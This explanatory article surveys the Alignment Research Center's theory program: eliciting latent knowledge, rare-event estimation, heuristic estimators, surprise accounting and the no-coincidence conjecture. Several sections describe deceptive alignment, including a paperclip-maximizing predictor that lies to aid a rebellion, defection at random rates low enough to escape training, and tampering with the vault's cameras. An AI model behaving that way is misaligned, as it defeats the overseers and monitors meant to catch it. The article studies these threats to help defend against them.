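# Intermediate results in the Alignment Research Center's heuristic-arguments program, from anomaly detection to rare-event estimation

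## The problem ARC set out to solve and why it needed nearer goals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting machine learning systems to do what people intend. Its current research is theoretical, and it aims to explain formally how neural networks come to behave as they do. ARC also incubated ARC Evals, which tests what AI models can do on their own. That group became a separate nonprofit, METR, in December 2023 and has no part in the theory program.

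The theory program grew out of a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with a story about a vault. An AI system guards a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to run the machinery. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes in the camera feed and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the video the camera would record. People rate the predicted videos, the designers train a model to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video this model rates highly.

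But the raters see only the video. Some sequences of actions might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the predicted video would look perfect. Nothing in the search favors a plan that stops the thief over one that hides the theft. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them. A capable enough system might get around any set of sensors, and they thought it would be dangerous if the owner had to keep adding sensors to guard against the vault's own AI.

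To predict correctly what a tampered camera will show, however, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal computation. This is the sense in which the model "knows" about it. If the owner could get a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still in the room?", the search could reject the bad plans without anyone needing to understand how the tampering worked.

An obvious way to get answers is to train a reporter, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal state and replies to questions in ordinary language. Trainers would ask it about easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened, and hope that honesty carries over to the hard cases. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

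- The direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture into human terms. If the predictor stores what lies at each point in space, the translator finds the point that holds the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that answer.

In the easy cases the person is right, so the two reporters agree and score equally. They differ only where the video would fool a person, which is where the owner needs help. If the trainers ever mislabel an example, the simulator copies the mistake and scores better than the translator.

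Better training data does not remove the problem. Someone who operates the vault in secret can correctly label tricks that an observer would miss, and AI assistants could teach that operator new science, which would widen the range of tricks. But a reporter could still learn to imitate the best-informed human available to the trainers. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, may learn facts about the world with less computation than any process resembling human science, and ARC wanted a method that needs only a little more computation than training the same system without safeguards. Within that limit, the predictor could end up with knowledge that no labeler has.

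### The worst-case standard and deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues describe their way of working as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a situation in which it might produce a bad reporter. The builder can argue that the situation is implausible, but if that fails, the builder drops the method and starts again. To win, the breaker has to show a case where the model understands the question, the answer is plainly false, and the model knows that it is false.

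The breaker does not have to show that the situation is likely, because the worst-case standard requires a method to work for any model that training could plausibly produce, including one that is trying to defeat it. The main test case in the ELK report is a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a web of variables linked by probabilities. ARC did not think that real networks are this tidy, but a trained network might reason this way about some part of the world, so a method that fails on this case does not meet the standard.

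ARC uses such a severe rule because it worries that methods which depend on people being able to outthink the AI may stop working soon after AI passes human ability, with little warning and little time to invent replacements. The rule also has a practical benefit, since researchers can reject most ideas on paper. But ARC acknowledges that this approach may miss methods that exploit some structure of realistic networks. Someone who works with actual models could fairly complain that an exotic counterexample has ruled out a technique that would have worked on every network anyone will train.

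In *My research methodology*, Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible story of serious failure at 25–50%. That is a guess about whether a strategy will look sound to its inventors, and one that looks sound to them could still be flawed.

The clause about a model trying to defeat the method refers mainly to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects this to serve other aims later. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024) calls the inputs that set off the bad behavior defection triggers, and these carry some clue that training is over. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) gives a stylized example in which a network trained to predict videos ends up with the goal of maximizing the number of paperclips in the world. It predicts accurately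 during training because it concludes that its survival depends on this. Once in use, it gives a deliberately wrong answer when that would help a robot rebellion and so produce more paperclips.

In the vault example, the search procedure can land on a tampering plan without any such scheming, simply because that plan's video rates well. In both cases, good behavior on the training examples does not settle what the system will do elsewhere. Deceptive alignment makes this problem harder because the model's own reasoning determines when it fails. For this reason, ARC sometimes treats the training process as if it were an adversary, even though nobody has planted anything in the model.

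### The limits of sampling

People usually find out how a network behaves by running it. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple network that alternates between multiplying its input by a matrix of weights and applying a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number. Even for an MLP, calculating the average output exactly is usually infeasible. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard substitute, Monte Carlo sampling, which involves drawing $N$ random inputs, running each through the network and averaging the results.

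This average of $N$ outputs is typically off by about $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single output, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a circuit that outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs when a simple calculation predicts 50%, a difference that takes about 10,000 samples to notice.

This works very well for many purposes. The rule holds however complicated the network is, and the person using it doesn't need to know how the network works. A competing method that analyzes the network's structure has to do at least as well without that advantage.

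Sampling works less well for rare events. Suppose a model does something terrible on a fraction $p$ of inputs. On average, $N$ samples will contain $Np$ terrible outputs. When $p$ is well above $1/N$, counting them gives a decent estimate. When $p$ is far below $1/N$, the count is almost always zero. As Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, we cannot use a count of zero to distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. If a million samples contain no failures, we can be about 95% confident that the rate is below three in a million, but we can't tell how far below.

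That ceiling can be much too high for a system in wide use. Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that when people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviors will occur. At a failure rate of one in ten billion, a test with a million samples would show no failures 9,999 times in 10,000, but a service that answers two billion queries a day would fail about every five days. A deceptively aligned model could exploit this gap without recognizing when it is in training. It could defect at random, rarely enough that training would probably never catch it but often enough that it would eventually defect in use.

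The rate can also change, because inputs that are rare under the test distribution may become common once the model is in use, particularly if users search for them, as they do with chatbot "jailbreaks".

To say which outputs count as failures, ARC uses a catastrophe detector, a classifier that labels a model's output as catastrophic or not. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) reserves "catastrophic" for behavior that must never occur. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian does not qualify; an engineering assistant that proposes a doomsday device does. If $M$ is the model, $C$ the detector and $D$ a distribution of inputs, the quantity of interest is

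$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[C(M(x))=1].$$

The detector is also an unsolved part of the plan. The default idea is for a weaker, trusted model to inspect each output of the stronger one, with more time to think and the ability to ask questions and run experiments. Even if the detector catches bad outputs only occasionally, the estimate can still distinguish a deceptive model from a harmless one. But if the detector can never recognize certain bad outputs, a model that could identify those outputs could cause a catastrophe while its estimated risk stayed at zero. False alarms could also be common enough to obscure the real risk. ARC has put little work into building better detectors because it thinks the plan is more likely to fail at the estimation problem.

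Developers already use adversarial training to find failures that random sampling would miss. A team or a program searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the developers train the model on the ones it finds. This method does not help when the search finds nothing. ARC wants to estimate the probability of misbehavior from the structure of the network, without needing an example of a bad input. The estimate would rest on heuristic arguments, which are formal but unproved and which people can revise as new considerations come up.

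### Nearer goals and what they are worth

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer lays out the full plan as a pipeline. Researchers would watch a network during training and record structure as it appears. They would turn that record into advice for an algorithm that estimates how the network behaves. Given a description of the relevant inputs, the algorithm would estimate a quantity such as the probability of catastrophe, and training would then push that estimate down. The plan also requires a mathematical definition of good behavior.

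No single experiment can check all of this. ELK was also a poor target for daily work because researchers had nothing to try a solution on, since no real vault fools its owner with physics the owner has never heard of. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to have significant progress, or at least a clear sense of why the problem is hard, within a year. By late 2022 ARC was recommending that experimenters work on anomaly detection, which means flagging inputs on which a model gives its usual output for an unusual reason. Existing models pose hard versions of that problem but not of ELK. Two years later ARC made a similar case for estimating the probability of rare outputs. The probability of a formally specified event has a right answer, whereas "the diamond is in the room" is an informal idea that someone must first define.

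An intermediate deliverable here is a piece of work that has its own standard of success and that ARC could complete without finishing the full plan. It might be a definition, theorem, algorithm or experiment. It can be valuable in three ways.

An intermediate result can be a step toward the full plan. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), for example, compares the study of untrained networks to the base case of a proof by induction. A base case is worth little without the inductive step, so the result's value as a step depends on the rest of the plan.

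A nearer goal can test whether the plan can work. Failing to reach it may be as useful as succeeding, provided people learn from the failure. Christiano expected that even if the search for a worst-case method failed, it would probably turn up "hard cases", simple situations in which serious misalignment looks inevitable. Winer writes that if ARC kept failing to describe structure in simple models of computation, that would be "a huge red flag".

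An intermediate result can also be a tool, useful even to someone who thinks ARC's plan is hopeless. A bank that wants to know whether a supplier has tampered with its fraud model doesn't need a theory of deceptive alignment. ARC expected many groups to work on problems close to anomaly detection, most of them for unrelated reasons. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) acknowledges that only some of ARC's published pieces "can be independently motivated". The others have to be justified as steps or tests.

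A result can have one of these values and lack another. An impossibility proof can show that an approach won't work without producing usable software, and a practical detector may rely on a shortcut that a deceptive model would defeat.

Each of ARC's nearer problems therefore raises two questions. What is the result worth if the full plan fails, and does the simpler problem keep what made the original worst-case problem hard? ARC's toy versions of the vault show how easily a simplification can lose that difficulty. In one of them, a robot pushes rocks and a diamond around a grid in view of two cameras, and the task is to tell whether the diamond stayed put or other objects took its place in front of the cameras. ARC remarked that simply training a classifier to tell the cases apart should work, because in such a small world training has no obvious reason to favor the human simulator over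 the direct translator. A new method therefore has to do more than get the right answer on the grid.

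## 2022 to 2025: Attempts to define a heuristic argument

ARC wanted to predict a network's behavior from its structure and to tell when a familiar output arises for an unfamiliar reason, but in 2022 it had no definition of a "reason" that a computer could work with. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, described what such a definition should achieve and left finding one as an open problem. The paper is about mathematics and covers applications to machine learning only in a short appendix. Filan (2023) links the work to safety in the introduction to an interview with Xu, explaining that a formal account of heuristic reasoning might let ARC mathematically define an anomaly in a model's mechanism.

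### Best guesses without proof

Mathematicians often have good grounds for believing a statement that they cannot prove. One example is the statement that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes, such as 11 and 13, that differ by two. A random integer up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. It is very hard to calculate how often $x$ and $x+2$ are both prime, but if we treat the two events as independent, the probability is about $1/\ln^2 N$ and there should be about $N/\ln^2 N$ twin primes up to $N$. That number grows without limit, so we should expect infinitely many pairs.

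Treating the two events as unrelated is the presumption of independence, and pointing out a relation between them can overturn it. If $x$ is an odd prime, then $x+2$ is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. This and the other known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. The same reasoning about $x$ and $x+1$ wrongly predicts infinitely many pairs of primes, because it ignores the fact that one of the two numbers is always even.

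The presumption of independence fails less obviously for Fermat's last theorem. It predicts that $a^3+b^3=c^3$ has solutions in positive whole numbers, about three of them among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which would have a probability of about 5% if the estimate were right. The explanation is an identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Every large solution comes from a smaller one this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none. Once we know this, the estimated probability that a solution exists falls from 1 to 0.

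Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory and guessed that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned readers not to take the figure too seriously because, without a formal standard for heuristic arguments, they could not control for their own bias or count how often a similar argument would support a false claim.

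To get such a standard, they started from proof checking. A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement and a purported proof and decides whether the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator takes a formally specified quantity $Y$ and a set of arguments $\Pi=\{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m\}$, and returns its best estimate of $Y$, written $G(Y\mid\Pi)$. The 2022 paper used another symbol, and ARC adopted $G$ later. The estimator does not search for arguments, and it returns a default estimate if it receives none. It has to accept several arguments at once because one may undercut another, whereas a single valid proof is enough to establish a statement.

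Christiano and colleagues wanted an estimator with six properties:

- Constants: $G(c\mid\Pi)=c$ for any number $c$.
- Linearity: $G(aX+bY\mid\Pi)=a\,G(X\mid\Pi)+b\,G(Y\mid\Pi)$.
- Respect for proofs: anyone who has a proof that $Y\ge 0$ can turn it into an argument $\pi$ such that $G(Y\mid\Pi)\ge 0$ for every set $\Pi$ that contains $\pi$.
- Independence of irrelevant arguments: an argument with no bearing on $Y$ does not change the estimate of $Y$.
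- Invariance: repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- Presumption of independence: if $\Pi$ gives no reason to think that $X$ and $Y$ are related, then $G(XY\mid\Pi)=G(X\mid\Pi)\,G(Y\mid\Pi)$.

They knew of no estimator that has all six, and two of the six (the fourth and the last) are only informal.

Simple candidates are easy to rule out. Suppose an estimator returns the midpoint of the best proven bounds. Let $A$ and $B$ be bits, each 0 or 1, defined in such a complicated way that nobody can prove anything else about them. All we know about $AB$ is that it is 0 or 1, so its estimate is 1/2. The same goes for $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$. These four quantities always add up to 1, but their estimates add up to 2, so the estimator is not linear.

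The list does not require that a valid argument always improve the estimate, because even an ideal estimator could not guarantee this. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, and the default guess for their sum is 0. A proof that $A=1$ raises the guess to 1. If $B$ and $C$ are both $-1$, the true sum is $-1$ and the proof has made the guess worse. Someone who picks arguments to mislead can usually produce this effect. For some infinite sums they can push the estimate as high as they like, and letting two opponents take turns choosing arguments does not always fix the problem.

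This matters for ARC because its worst-case standard covers models that are trying to defeat the method. Christiano and colleagues thought that cherry-picked arguments could prevent convergence only for "poorly behaved" quantities. They acknowledged that if this could also happen for ordinary quantities, it would call the whole project into question.

Under the definition, a program that estimates a circuit's average output by random sampling also counts as a heuristic estimator, which ARC did not want. Its answer may be excellent, but the program works equally well on a circuit that someone has scrambled to hide its workings, and it does not show what in the circuit produces the answer. Christiano and colleagues wanted estimators that deduce the answer from the circuit's definition, but they could not state this requirement formally. Banning randomness would not be enough, since a program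 could sample at fixed points that look random.

Apart from alignment, the paper raises the question of whether there is a general rule behind the informal arguments that lead mathematicians to believe conjectures. Number theorists already use random models of the primes, but they judge case by case when a model applies. A good estimator would replace that judgment with a procedure.

### Following correlations through a circuit

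To make the problem more concrete, Christiano and colleagues turned to circuits, which compute an output from inputs through a fixed sequence of simple operations. Take three fair bits and the circuit

$$(x_1\ \text{AND}\ x_2)\ \text{AND}\ (x_2\ \text{AND}\ x_3).$$

The circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three bits are 1, which happens with probability 1/8. Each inner AND is 1 with probability 1/4, so presuming that they are independent gives an estimate of $1/4\times 1/4=1/16$. This estimate is too low because both inner ANDs depend on $x_2$.

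We can correct the estimate by adding the covariance of the two inner values. The covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is $\mathbb{E}[XY]-\mathbb{E}[X]\mathbb{E}[Y]$, the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here it is 1/16, and adding it to the first guess of 1/16 gives 1/8.

An appendix to the 2022 paper gives rules for calculating the covariance without first knowing the answer, by working through a circuit one operation at a time. The paper describes them for arithmetic circuits, which add and multiply numbers, with inputs drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1).

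Mean propagation is the simplest version. It keeps only an estimate $\mu$ of the average value at each step of the circuit. It adds the means at an addition, which is always correct, and multiplies them at a multiplication, which is the presumption of independence. For a standard normal input $z$, it estimates the average of $z^2$ as 0 instead of 1 because it treats the two factors of $z$ as independent.

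Covariance propagation also keeps an estimate $\sigma_{ij}$ of the covariance between every pair of steps. When step $k$ multiplies steps $i$ and $j$, the rules are

$$\mu_k=\mu_i\mu_j+\sigma_{ij},\qquad \sigma_{k\ell}=\sigma_{i\ell}\,\mu_j+\mu_i\,\sigma_{j\ell},$$

where $\ell$ is any earlier step. The rule for the mean is exact if its inputs are. The rule for the covariance involves a guess about how three quantities vary together, and it treats them as jointly normal.

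These rules also work on the three bits, because AND is multiplication for values of 0 and 1. Each bit has mean 1/2 and variance 1/4. The covariance of $x_1x_2$ with $x_2$ is $1/2\times 1/4=1/8$. The covariance of $x_1x_2$ with $x_2x_3$ is then $1/8\times 1/2=1/16$, which gives the output a mean of 1/8 without listing the eight possible inputs. The method is still only approximate. Because bits are not normally distributed, a similar rule estimates the variance of the output as 9/128, when the true variance is 14/128.

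Some relations do not show up in any pair of variables. Let $X$ and $Y$ be independent fair coin flips with values $+1$ and $-1$, and let $Z=XY$. Every pair is independent and every covariance is zero, but $XYZ$ always equals 1. Cumulants measure relations of this kind. The first cumulant of a variable is its mean, and the cumulant of two variables is their covariance. For three variables it is what remains of the average product after we subtract everything that the means and covariances account for:

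$$\kappa(X,Y,Z)=\mathbb{E}[XYZ]-\mu_X\mu_Y\mu_Z-\mu_X\sigma_{YZ}-\mu_Y\sigma_{XZ}-\mu_Z\sigma_{XY},$$

where each $\mu$ is a mean and each $\sigma$ a covariance.

The average of a product of $n$ variables is a sum over all the ways of dividing the variables into groups. Each division contributes the product of its groups' cumulants. For the coin flips, $\kappa(X,Y,Z)=1$.

Cumulant propagation carries these statistics through the circuit and sets any cumulant it does not track to zero. This generalizes the presumption of independence by assuming, for example, that three variables have no three-way interaction until someone identifies one. Tracking every cumulant takes a lot of computation, so an argument $\pi$ can be a list of the ones to track. An estimator can combine two arguments by tracking every cumulant on either list. Christiano and colleagues found that higher cumulants improved their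 estimates in practice, but did not publish the experiments.

Cumulant propagation has every property on the list except respect for proofs. It can return a negative estimate for the average of a square. Suppose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ have mean 0 and variance 1, that $X$ and $Y$ have covariance 0.9, and that $Y$ and $Z$ do too. If nobody has calculated the covariance of $X$ and $Z$, the method sets it to zero, and then

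$$\mathbb{E}[(X-2Y+Z)^2]=6-3.6-3.6+0=-1.2.$$

Two variables that both follow $Y$ so closely must also be related to each other. The distribution that adds the least information gives them a covariance of $0.9\times 0.9=0.81$, which raises the estimate to 0.42. A similar repair works whenever only covariances are missing, but it makes the algorithm slower. For higher cumulants, Christiano and colleagues knew of no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown. Replacing negative estimates with zero would discard information, and a simple version of that fix would break linearity.

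Cumulant propagation estimates the average output of a formula with random inputs, so it can be useful even to people who doubt ARC's plan. In 2022 the method came with no guarantee of accuracy, and ARC pointed out that it is easy to construct circuits on which covariance propagation does worse than no estimate at all. ARC returned to cumulant propagation in 2026 with an improved algorithm for random networks.

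### The matrix completion prizes

The negative squares led ARC to run a contest in 2023. *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered \$5,000 for a solution to either of two questions about positive semidefinite (PSD) matrices. A symmetric matrix $B$ is PSD if $v^TBv\ge 0$ for every vector $v$. Every covariance matrix is PSD, because $v^TBv$ is then the variance of a weighted sum, which cannot be negative.

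ARC first asked whether an algorithm, given $m$ entries of an $n\times n$ matrix, including the diagonal, can tell in time roughly $nm$ whether some choice of the missing entries makes the matrix PSD. The second question was whether an algorithm, given a matrix $A$ and $m$ chosen entries of $AA^T$, can find a PSD matrix that agrees with $AA^T$ on those entries, also in time roughly $nm$. Each entry of $AA^T$ is a sum of $n$ products, so calculating the $m$ entries directly already takes about $nm$ steps. ARC was therefore asking whether an algorithm can make a coherent guess about the rest with almost no extra computation.

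Each offer was meant to last three months, and ARC later kept the contest open until the end of September. A proof that the task is too hard would also have won if it relied on a hardness assumption from the existing literature. The answer could be slightly wrong, with eigenvalues as low as $-\varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$, but the running time could depend only logarithmically on the precision, so that each extra digit would add a little work rather than multiply it.

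Nobody solved either problem completely. ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* announced three partial prizes of \$500. One went to Elad Hazan for solving a related problem and pointing out a relevant paper, one to Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos for their analysis, and one to Shalev Ben-David for reducing the problem to calculating the gamma 2 norm, a known quantity. ARC concluded that it had probably not overlooked a simple solution. It guessed that an algorithm with polynomial dependence on precision might exist, though even this looked challenging. In January 2024, after the contest had closed, *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) presented solutions of this weaker kind.

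ARC also changed what it wanted from an estimator. It had hoped that one argument $\pi$ would make the estimate of $v^TAA^Tv$ non-negative for every $v$ at once. A more general version of this property requires a non-negative estimate of $f(x)$ whenever $\pi$ proves that $f(x)\ge 0$ for all $x$. Neyman had meanwhile proved that if a fast estimator had this general property and ARC's other desired properties, the complexity classes P and PP would be equal. Such an estimator is therefore unlikely to exist, because problems in PP include deciding whether a circuit outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs, and hardly anyone expects a fast algorithm for that.

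ARC therefore settled for a weaker requirement, under which the estimate for a particular $v$ has to be non-negative only once someone supplies a proof about that $v$. The estimator's covariance estimates may then be inconsistent with each other, as long as nobody has yet pointed out the inconsistency.

The contest produced an intermediate result that is useful outside ARC's plan, because filling in a partly known matrix is a standard problem and Angell's algorithms don't depend on anything about neural networks. The contest also served as a test for ARC, with a negative outcome.

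### Surprise accounting

Even with a perfect estimator, ARC would need a way to tell good arguments from bad ones. A proof that checks all $2^n$ inputs of a circuit is valid, but it hardly explains anything. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes a score in bits, the units of information theory:

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise of the fact, given the explanation}.$$

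The first term counts the times something in the explanation worked out for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the fact would still be if everything the explanation leaves out were chance. A lower total means a better explanation.

The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight input bits. Its top and bottom halves take the same eight bits, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 inputs. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips all coming up heads, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

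The last gate is an OR, which takes one bit to specify because it could have been an AND. An OR of two random values is TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is $256\log_2(1/0.75)\approx 106.25$ bits. The NOT gates always differ between the two halves in the first layer and always match in later layers, for a total of 15 coincidences. These make the halves slightly anticorrelated and raise the chance of TRUE to about 78%. Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This takes seven more bits to specify and explains all the remaining surprise, because the bottom half is then the exact negation of the top half.

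| Explanation | Its own surprise (bits) | Remaining surprise (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The NOT gates save less than a tenth of a bit on their own but more once the last pattern is in place, so a search that kept only large immediate gains would have stopped too early.

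The last explanation in the table is also a proof, though an explanation doesn't have to be one. With ARC's support, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others wrote formal proofs of minimum levels of accuracy for a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models. They found that proofs which used more of the network's structure gave better bounds for their length. But a proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between all parts of the network, including interactions that don't matter, so the short proofs gave loose bounds. Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic explanation of the same network that approximated the error terms from these interactions, and it came much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs did.

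The score resembles the Bayesian information criterion, which also balances how well a model fits against how many parameters it has. Interpretability researchers can use the score to decide whether a lookup table counts as an explanation of memorized facts. It does if no other explanation has a lower total.

Counting the OR gate as one bit assumes that AND and OR were equally likely, which is fair here because the person who built the circuit picked the gates at random. The counting is harder for a trained network because nobody has such a simple account of how it came about. ARC hoped to write an explanation with adjustable parameters and tune them during the network's own training to minimize total surprise. In 2024 this was a proposal without a working algorithm.

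### Errors that nobody can predict

The six properties from 2022 did not determine what an estimator should do, so ARC looked for more properties. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) starts from the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any error it could predict.

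Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101},\sqrt{102},\dots,\sqrt{120}$. The best estimate for each digit before calculating any roots is 4.5, so the estimate for the sum is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90. With all twenty proofs, the estimate reaches the true value, 78. Before seeing each proof, nobody could have predicted whether it would raise or lower the estimate.

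Christiano and colleagues express this as a property called iterated estimation. For any set of arguments $\Pi$ and any smaller set $\Pi'$ contained in it,

$$G\big(G(Y\mid\Pi)\mid\Pi'\big)=G(Y\mid\Pi').$$

The estimator's guess about what it would say after more arguments should equal what it says now. A companion property, error orthogonality, requires that the error in one estimate be uncorrelated, by the estimator's own reckoning, with its estimate of anything else:

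$$G\big((Y-G(Y\mid\Pi))\cdot G(X\mid\Pi_1)\mid\Pi_2\big)=0,$$

where $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ are both contained in $\Pi$.

Both equations have $G$ inside $G$, which causes two problems. A programmer could cheat on iterated estimation by adding a special rule that recognizes expressions of that form and returns the required answer. The equations also give little help in finding $G$, because even the simplest case depends on how $G$ handles its own code.

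The obvious fix is to replace the outer $G$ with an ordinary average over some distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of problems. An estimator $f$ is then accurate with respect to a predictor $X$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(Y-f(Y))\,X\big]=0.$$

This means its errors are uncorrelated with $X$, so adding a multiple of $X$ would not improve it. Linear regression produces estimators with this property, and it seemed a natural way to merge several rough estimates into one. Christiano and colleagues tried it on two problems and had difficulty with both.

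The first problem is to find the average product of $n$ jointly normal variables with mean zero. For four variables the answer is $\sigma_{12}\sigma_{34}+\sigma_{13}\sigma_{24}+\sigma_{14}\sigma_{23}$, with one term for each way of pairing the variables. For twenty variables there are 654,729,075 terms. Some large parts of this sum are easy to calculate, and each part is a rough estimate of the whole. But finding the linear combination of parts that is accurate with respect to all of them is provably #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no other accurate method is fast either. They can find approximately accurate combinations quickly in some cases, but leave the general case open.

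The second problem is the permanent of a matrix. To calculate it, we choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them, and add up the products over all possible choices. The row sums, the column sums and the sum of the whole matrix give three rough estimates, $R$, $C$ and $M$ respectively. Regression can merge these quickly, but the result is unreasonable. For $2\times 2$ matrices with independent standard normal entries, the merged estimate is $0.8(R+C)-0.4M$. If the matrix has a single 1 and three zeros, $R$ and $C$ are 0 and $M$ is 1/8, so the estimate is $-0.05$, even though a matrix without negative entries cannot have a negative permanent. The formula $RC/M$ is more sensible and correctly gives 0 here, but it isn't accurate in the technical sense over any natural distribution.

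ARC rejected accuracy as a formalization because it would rule out an estimator that looks right and require others that look wrong or take too long to compute. The question of how to formalize the principle remained open, and by the time the paper came out, ARC had mostly moved on to modeling the statistics of a network's internal values directly. Complexity theorists can still use the hardness theorem, and the problem of how to merge two partial sums of the same large sum is easy to state without mentioning heuristic arguments.

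### The no-coincidence conjecture

All this work assumes that networks' behavior has short explanations, which may not be true of some networks. Christiano and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that every true mathematical statement has a heuristic argument for its plausibility, but they had no estimator, so the claim was too vague to test.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) tries to make the belief precise. The name comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of $\pi$ were 3s, for example, we would expect someone to be able to explain why.

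The formal version is about reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backward, so that different inputs always give different outputs. Let $C$ be a reversible circuit that turns $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits. The coincidence, $P(C)$, is that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs of this kind. If $C$ shuffled its inputs at random, each would have a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of producing such an output, and the chance that none of them does would be about

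$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n=10$ this is about $10^{-445}$. But some circuits do have the property. One that flips every bit has it, for an obvious reason.

The conjecture states that there is an algorithm $V$, running in polynomial time, that takes a circuit $C$ and a string of advice $\pi$, and that satisfies two conditions:

- whenever $C$ has property $P$, some advice string makes $V$ accept, and the length of that string grows only polynomially with the number of gates in $C$;
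- when someone draws a reversible circuit at random, there is a 99% chance that no advice of this length makes $V$ accept it.

ARC suggests defining a "random" circuit as $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates. Each gate applies a randomly chosen one of the $8!=40{,}320$ reversible operations on three bits to three randomly assigned wires.

Two earlier versions were abandoned. In the first, the coincidence was that a circuit always outputs 1. A verifier could check this well enough by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation. Many natural kinds of deep random circuit also give the same output on almost every input, so the property wasn't surprising. The second version used circuits that turn $2n$ bits into $n$ bits and never output all zeros. Sampling no longer helped, but the random circuits were still too predictable. Reversible circuits appear to solve both problems.

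The 99% makes the conjecture new. With 100% in its place, the statement would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists reject. Any ordinary circuit can be turned into a reversible one that leaves its last $n$ bits unchanged when the ordinary circuit outputs 1 and flips them when it outputs 0. The reversible circuit has property $P$ exactly when the ordinary one never outputs 1. With a perfect verifier, every formula with no solution would therefore have a short proof that it has none. ARC's conjecture allows the verifier to be wrong sometimes, as long as it accepts at most 1% of random circuits.

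If a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the rest, the heuristic probability that it has property $P$ is about $1/e$, or 37%. Some circuits of this form presumably have $P$ with no further explanation, so a verifier that must accept every circuit with $P$ probably cannot avoid accepting some without it.

ARC thinks the conjecture is probably true but impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out flukes. A counterexample would be more useful to ARC than a proof that relies on a trick. ARC writes that a refutation might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction, unless the fault lay in how the conjecture was worded.

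The conjecture keeps much of the original problem's difficulty, because its first condition covers every circuit with the property, including one that an adversary designed to hide how it works. But the condition requires only that good advice exist. Checking a deceptive model also requires finding that advice, and the conjecture would not help with that even if it were true.

It is also about circuits that look little like neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version that uses networks with random weights. They first had to find out when such networks behave like random functions. Their main theorem gives a simple test for deep, wide networks with suitably scaled weights. The outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function $\sigma$, the nonlinear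 function applied at each layer, is nonlinear and has an average of zero on standard normal inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)}[\sigma(z)]=0.$$

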